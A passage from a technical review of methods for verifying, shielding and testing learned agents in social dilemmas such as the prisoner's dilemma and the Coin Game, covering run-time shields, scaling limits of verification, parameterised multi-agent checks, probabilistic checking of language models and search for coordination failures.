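- Defecting is the partner's best reply to a punishment of any length.

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the last two. The agent is then a finite-state machine small enough to check by hand. It is nice, and it retaliates after every unprovoked defection. It isn't defensible, because an opponent that always defects gains 5 points on it each time a punishment ends. With δ = 0.9 and two rounds of punishment, that opponent averages 2.33 points per round, compared with 3 for a steady cooperator.

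Trained networks can only approximate the first assumption. The practical version of the agent estimates each debit by simulating many continuations of the game, and it punishes when the sum of the estimates exceeds a threshold. If the partner takes exactly the action that the agent's own cooperative policy recommends, the agent sets the debit to 0. If the partner cooperates in some other, equally good way, the estimates are zero on average but vary, so their running total is a random walk that eventually crosses any threshold. In a game without an end, the agent would therefore defect first against a partner that had always cooperated. A higher threshold delays this but lets a real defector gain more before the agent punishes it.

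In the experiments the agent did well. Lerer and Peysakhovich paired strategies 1,000 times each in the Coin Game, where players can take each other's coins:

| Strategy | Average reward against itself | Loss against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

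A variant that punished every departure from its own preferred cooperative action, and did so forever, scored almost exactly like always-defect.

The hand-written rule divides the proof into two parts. Niceness follows if the rule never starts a punishment without a defection and the cooperative network never takes a defecting action. The second condition doesn't depend on memory or on the partner's history. In the Coin Game, the board has 25 cells and holds at most one coin, so the network can receive at most 25 × 25 × 51 = 31,875 inputs, and one could check on all of them that its top-scored action never takes the partner's coin. The switching rule is ordinary code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, so a machine-checked proof that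 such a short rule runs as written now looks practical. That proof would not cover the networks that the rule calls.

### Monitors that block a first defection

A run-time monitor, also called a shield, checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any action that a rule forbids. To enforce niceness in the prisoner's dilemma, it needs one bit of memory to record whether the other player has defected. Until that happens, the monitor replaces each of the agent's defections with cooperation. The agent is then nice in games of any length, whatever its network computes. This corrects the behavior of the network with the drifting hidden unit. A softmax policy that samples its actions also becomes strictly nice, which it cannot be on its own.

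The monitor must detect the other player's moves correctly, and some permitted action must always be available. The second condition holds in the Coin Game, where a player next to the partner's coin can step in another direction. In other games, the last chance to avoid a violation may come several steps before it happens, so the monitor has to look ahead, using a model of the game to compute the risk of each action and blocking those above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this kind of monitor, called a shield, on a grid where an agent must reach a goal without being caught. The shield assumes worst-case behavior from the pursuer, and the shielded agent consistently avoids it. In a second task, crossing slippery ground near lava, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

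A monitor that blocks too many actions prevents the agent from doing its task, so *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields by both safety and the share of actions they still allow. The monitor for niceness does well on the share of allowed actions because it forbids only defection and stops intervening once the other player defects.

Shields also enforce whatever rule their designer writes, even a bad one. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used them in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating earns more but is riskier. Depending on the rule, the shields could steer the learning agents toward either the cooperative or the non-cooperative equilibrium.

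Punishment is harder to enforce. In the prisoner's dilemma, a monitor can replace cooperation with defection in the round after a defection, but in a game with movement, there may be no single action that counts as punishment. In the Coin Game, a new coin appears with probability 0.1 per step, so in 35% of cases the agent still has no coin to take in return after ten steps. When a coin does appear, it may be the wrong color, or the defector may reach it first.

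A fitting punishment must also take away more reward than the defector gained, without lasting too long, so the monitor has to estimate that gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a learned estimate can be wrong because cooperative policies never take the partner's coins, so their training games contain no examples of what happens afterward. They had to train the estimator on a mixture of cooperative, defecting and random play before it was accurate enough.

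A monitor that wrongly blocks a defection makes the agent miss one punishment, but one that wrongly forces a defection makes the agent defect first, and a partner who reciprocates will defect in return. A monitor that forces punishment therefore needs a much more reliable record of who defected.

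## What limits the size of systems that can be checked

A monitor or hand-written rule stays small no matter how large the networks it controls are. Verifying the networks themselves takes computation that grows with the size of the network, the number of rounds, the number of agents, the size of each agent's observation, and the number of opponents whose behavior the model doesn't restrict. Each method handles some of these factors well and others badly.

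### Changing one factor at a time

The table compares two ways of checking whether one of Crayton's networks, which has 32 recurrent ReLUs, retaliates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that may play any sequence of moves. The first is to play out every possible sequence. The second is to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with an integer variable for each opponent move and for each ReLU in each round.

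| System | Network evaluations in exhaustive play | Whole-number variables in the MILP, at most |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,023 | 330 |
| 64 hidden units | 1,023, each with 3.7 times as many weights | 650 |
| 20 rounds | 1,048,575 | 660 |
| Three free opponents | 153,391,689 | 350 |
| Moves observed with continuous noise | infinitely many | 330 |
| Opponent always cooperates | 10 | 0 |

Solvers rule out many cases at once, so the last column shows which changes enlarge the problem, not how long it takes to solve.

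*Network size* matters most for exact solvers. Exhaustive play and Markov chains only require running the network, so the time they take grows in proportion to the number of weights. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* compares networks of different sizes using an MILP search on the Pendulum task. At the strictest target height, the search to step 20 took 183 seconds for a policy with 10 recurrent units and 6,012 seconds for one with 20. A policy with two layers of 10 timed out at 10,000 seconds. On Cart Pole, the two-layer network was faster. Two layers of 16 units took at most 12 seconds, while a single layer of 32 timed out for two of the four angle limits. The number of units is therefore at best a rough guide to solving time. To shorten the search, a developer can use tighter bounds, which reduce the number of variables, or train a smaller network.

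*The number of rounds* limits every method that follows play forward. The work of checking a retaliation property by exhaustive play doubles with each added round, and the solver's time on Lunar Lander grew by more than half with each step. If someone can find an inductive invariant, the work no longer grows with the number of rounds.

*The size of the observation* affects verifiers that split input ranges. Cutting each range in half once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, 256 for eight and 65,536 for 16. Adding agents can enlarge each agent's observation, which in Simple Spread grows from 8 numbers with two agents to 16 with four. Splitting on the signs of ReLUs avoids this growth in the number of boxes.

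Opponents that can play any move in each round are a problem for methods that list histories or states, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the agent observes moves exactly, a verifier can check niceness (never defecting first) using only an opponent that always cooperates. For retaliation (defecting after the opponent defects), linear bounds on the network's outputs can sometimes cover all earlier moves at once.

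*Adding agents* multiplies the number of joint states. Gross measured this in a game where agents take turns choosing between slot machines of different risk. With the agents free to choose, the largest model that fit in memory had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states. That is 12 × 2^23, which is consistent with each agent doubling the number of states. With trained policies fixed, Gross checked more than 100 agents. The limit was then the time needed to build each state, because that time grew exponentially with the number of agents.

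### Any number of identical agents

In an open system, where agents join and leave, a verifier cannot finish by checking two agents, then three, then four. *Parameterised verification* reduces the question about every number of agents to a few finite checks. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, developed it for agents that perceive through a neural network and act by a hand-written rule. They require that:

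- Every agent is a copy of one template and starts in the same state.
- In each round, an agent can react to which actions occurred, but not to who took them or how many did.
- The formula concerns a fixed number of steps and a fixed number m of agents, for example "any two agents are alive after five steps". It claims either that something holds on every course of play or that some suitable course exists, without mixing the two.

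The second condition makes the reduction possible. If an agent reacts only to the set of actions, then one agent guarding and one resting affect it exactly as a thousand agents would if some guarded and the rest rested. A single "zero-one" agent can therefore stand for all the others. It records which template states are occupied, but not how many agents are in each. Suppose the template is a group version of grim trigger that starts calm and becomes angry for good once anyone defects. A thousand such agents have 2^1000 joint states, but the zero-one agent has three: all calm, all angry, or some of each. A template with s states gives up to 2^s − 1 sets of occupied states, so the number of states to check depends on each agent's memory instead of the number of agents.

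To prove a claim about every course, the verifier checks a system of m ordinary agents and a second system that adds the zero-one agent. If both satisfy the formula, so does every system of m or more agents. To prove that some course exists, the verifier finds the smallest number n of ordinary agents that can reproduce everything the zero-one agent does within the time limit, then checks every system of m to n agents. If the formula holds for n agents, it also holds for any larger number. Kouvaros and colleagues call such a number an *emergence threshold*.

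The test case was a social dilemma about guarding a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent that guards loses 2 points. Resting restores 1 point if somebody guards, but if nobody does, everyone loses 3. An agent with no points left dies. A network with one input (the agent's health) and two layers of four ReLUs decides whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest. During training, four copies of the network played together.

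The first property was that some course of play leaves at least two agents alive. Two agents can manage this for two rounds but not for three. Three agents can manage it for three, four and five rounds, so the threshold is 3, and the verifier needed at most three ordinary agents to establish it. The threshold is 3 because, with one guard per round, n agents together lose 2 points and regain at most n − 1, so a pair loses at least 1 point per round while three agents can break even. If the network volunteers whenever health is at least 3, three agents can survive forever by taking turns. Their health is 3, 3 and 2 points after three rounds and returns to those values every three rounds.

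Kouvaros and colleagues also timed larger groups, which the method doesn't need to check:

| Agents | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 61 s |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 133 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 2.3 s | 4.3 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 3.4 s | 18 s | 96 s |
| 6 | 5.1 s | 18 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

Solving time does not rise steadily with the number of agents. Over five rounds, the solver took far less time with four agents than with three, perhaps because it found a surviving course sooner.

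The second property was that two or three named agents survive on *every* course. It fails after one round for any number of agents, because the hand-written rule allows all the volunteers to rest and lose their 3 points at once. This doesn't show that trained agents would all rest.

Group grim trigger meets the conditions because it depends only on whether anyone defected. Tit-for-tat toward a particular partner does not, since the agent would have to know who defected. "Contribute if at least one other player did" also fails, because an agent that contributed and observes only that some players contributed and some didn't can't tell whether anyone else contributed. The framework can include one outsider that may do anything, by giving it the role of the environment, whose actions every agent can react to.

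### Checking agents one by one

If the agents are not copies of one another, another shortcut is to check each of them separately. For n agents, a verifier then runs n small checks, which can be done in parallel, instead of one check of the joint system. Marzari and colleagues define the problem this way for teams, so that a team violates its property if at least one agent chooses a forbidden action with some observation and some memory that could arise in play.

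Checking each agent separately is enough if the group's property can fail only when a single agent does something forbidden, and if each check covers everything the other agents might do. Niceness, which means never defecting first, can be checked this way. If each of five agents is nice whatever the others do, none of them ever defects, because the first defection would have to come from an agent that had not yet seen one.

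Other properties depend on the combination of the agents' choices. Two drones can each move to an empty cell and collide because they chose the same one. Recovery from mistakes also depends on both players. Two copies of the forgiving one-unit policy can defect forever after one mistake.

Marzari and colleagues limit their definition to fully cooperative teams, whose members share one property and have known policies. An opponent with its own interests can steer an agent into a memory state where the agent misbehaves, so the check has to cover histories that teammates would never produce. The players may also disagree about which outcomes are violations. The limit makes sense for claims about what happens between the players, such as whether one can exploit another, but it is stricter than necessary for niceness and immediate retaliation, which describe one agent's behavior against every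 opponent. Even for teams, Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough to guarantee the safety of the whole team.

### When the model differs from the real environment

Verification also takes less computation when the model of the environment is simpler. A proof about that model applies to the real environment only if the model allows everything the real environment can do.

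Cart Pole shows how a small error can matter. The force that tips a leaning pole over depends on the sine of its angle, which an MILP can't represent exactly. The policy observes angles up to 24 degrees, or 0.419 radians. A straight line joining the ends of the sine curve over that range, starting from 0, lies below the curve by up to about 0.005. If the line replaces the sine, the modeled pole falls slightly too slowly, so a proof that the policy keeps it upright might not hold for the real pole. Letting the sine term take any value between the line and the line plus 0.005 fixes this, because the real pole is then one of the cases covered. The framework of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* can express this, because its environment can move to any state in a set.

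The paper calls its restriction to linear constraints insignificant, arguing that linear pieces can approximate other systems to any precision. But a precise approximation can still err in the wrong direction, and a balanced pole is unstable, so small errors grow. Reducing the error to below one in a million on this range also takes about 95 line segments instead of one, which adds integer variables at every step.

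The rules of the prisoner's dilemma can be modeled exactly, so errors in its model come from elsewhere, such as lost messages. If a message were lost mid-game and both inputs for the opponent's last move were left at 0, one of Crayton's networks would receive an input that no modeled history produces, and a proof about those histories would not cover its response. A verifier can add "no message" as a third possible move, but this raises the number of evaluations for exhaustive play over ten rounds from 1,023 to 29,524.

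Adding possibilities to a model is safe for proving properties that must hold on every course of play, but not for proving what a player *can* achieve. For example, a proof that a player can restore cooperation might rely on an option that exists only in the model.

### Transformers and language-model agents

Exact encodings don't fit language models, which are transformers. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers compare each token with the earlier ones by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input, turn the results into weights with a softmax, and take a weighted average. An exact MILP encoding requires piecewise linear operations, and Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and softmax are not piecewise linear.

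An attention layer contains a great many products of two variables. A verifier can bound each product, but the bounds are loose. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the best linear bounds on x·y allow any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true value is 0. Splitting each range in half gives four boxes and reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25.

Another obstacle is that a transformer processes the whole text, which gets longer every round. If each round adds two tokens, then after 100 rounds each attention head compares 20,100 pairs of tokens. An inductive invariant for a recurrent policy is a set of hidden states, but a transformer has no fixed-size hidden state to build one from. Limiting the model to its last few thousand tokens would make the number of states finite, but still far too large to list.

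Running the model avoids both problems. If the opponent can only cooperate or defect and the model always picks its most likely reply, exhaustive play works as it does for any other policy. At one second per reply, checking ten rounds would take 17 minutes, and checking 20 rounds would take 12 days. Exhaustive play is infeasible when the opponent can write free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 different 50-token messages in a single round.

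Language models usually sample their replies, so a verifier may also want the probability of a bad one. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, compute it for one prompt at a time by building a Markov chain whose states are partial texts. From each state, the chain follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and sends the remaining probability to a "discarded" state. It also discards texts whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and it cuts off texts after 20 tokens. The PRISM model checker then computes the probability of finishing with a text that has some property φ. The true probability lies in a known interval:

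P_chain(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_chain(φ) + P(discarded) + P(cut off)

The lower bound holds because the chain keeps only texts the model can produce, each with its true probability. The upper bound assumes that every discarded or cut-off text would have had the property.

Spieker and colleagues first applied this to a small GPT-2 model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part. A version trained on 15% of the possible parts got every test sequence right, but on average 9.3% of its probability went to discarded texts. The researchers also checked whether the steps came in a permissible order, and found no violations in the chains for models trained on at least 10% of the parts. They note that this doesn't prove the absence of violations, but the interval still limits their probability, which is at most 2.6% on average for the best-trained model. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01%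 left about 1.9% of the probability discarded, because the model spreads it over very many unlikely texts.

The chains for the well-trained models had about 16 states. The chains for a larger model that writes chemical formulas, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, averaged 13,150 states. Building a chain took 485 seconds per prompt, and checking it took another 43 seconds.

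Longer games would widen the interval. If the chain discards 0.1% of the probability in each round, the upper bound on the chance of defecting first is about 9.5% after 100 rounds, even if no text in the chain contains a defection. The verifier also has to fix the opponent's messages in advance or use a separate chain for each possible message.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a program checks each message between the agents against the rules of the protocol before delivering it. If a message breaks a firm rule, for instance by referring to a deadline that has passed, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is valid but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, the program marks it and delivers it. If the program is correct, no message that breaks a firm rule reaches the other agent. This guarantee doesn't cover the outcome of the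 negotiation or the agents' reasons.

An auction experiment shows how much such a check can miss. Three agents submitted sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. The winning agent valued the item at 90. It bid 90 in all 30 trials when the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout, but in one of 30 when they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right agent won every time, and an inaccurate bid breaks no rule about the form of messages, so checking the outcome and the messages would not have revealed the difference.

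In a bargaining task over two goods, both models reached agreement in every trial that used the protocol. With the checks on, the standard deviation of the deals' efficiency fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger. With 30 trials per condition, the second difference could easily be due to chance. In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. That test ran without the message checks, so it is no evidence for or against them.

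### Testing where proof is out of reach

When no proof is feasible, a tester can at least look for failures where they are most likely. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose starting positions for teams that learned by Q-learning. Since the agents share a reward, their highest estimates of future reward should roughly agree. The method measures the total disagreement at the starting state s:

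D(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of |max Q_i(s) − max Q_j(s)|

It runs a test only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% of random starting positions pass. Computing D(s) takes one evaluation of each network and no simulation.

The researchers counted a game as a failure if its total reward fell within roughly the worst 5% under random testing. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. The table shows the share of executed games that failed.

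| Task | Networks | Random tests | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm with disagreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | separate | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | separate | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | shared | 5.0% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | shared | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the first row, the filtered search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 games, while random testing needed 25,000 games to find 1,250. In the third row, the filter removed most of the genetic algorithm's advantage. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a game in which two agents hold off zombies, starting positions barely affect the result. In 63% to 85% of failures in that game, the disagreement never exceeded the threshold.

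A low reward can also have causes other than poor coordination. With two separately trained agents in Simple Spread, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures, but also in 21.7% of the other games. Because the filter is designed to pick suspicious cases, the 22.7% figure doesn't estimate how often the agents fail in ordinary play.

The filter would not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, because it relies on a shared reward. An agent that expects to exploit its partner should predict a higher return than the partner does, so disagreement between their predictions is not a sign of an error. Gross and colleagues found that the filter's benefit shrank as they replaced shared reward with individual reward, and practically vanished once more than 90% of the reward was individual. For a reciprocal agent, the gap between its scores for cooperating and defecting might be a more suitable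 signal. A tester could start from histories where that gap is smallest and search nearby for a missed punishment or an unprovoked defection.
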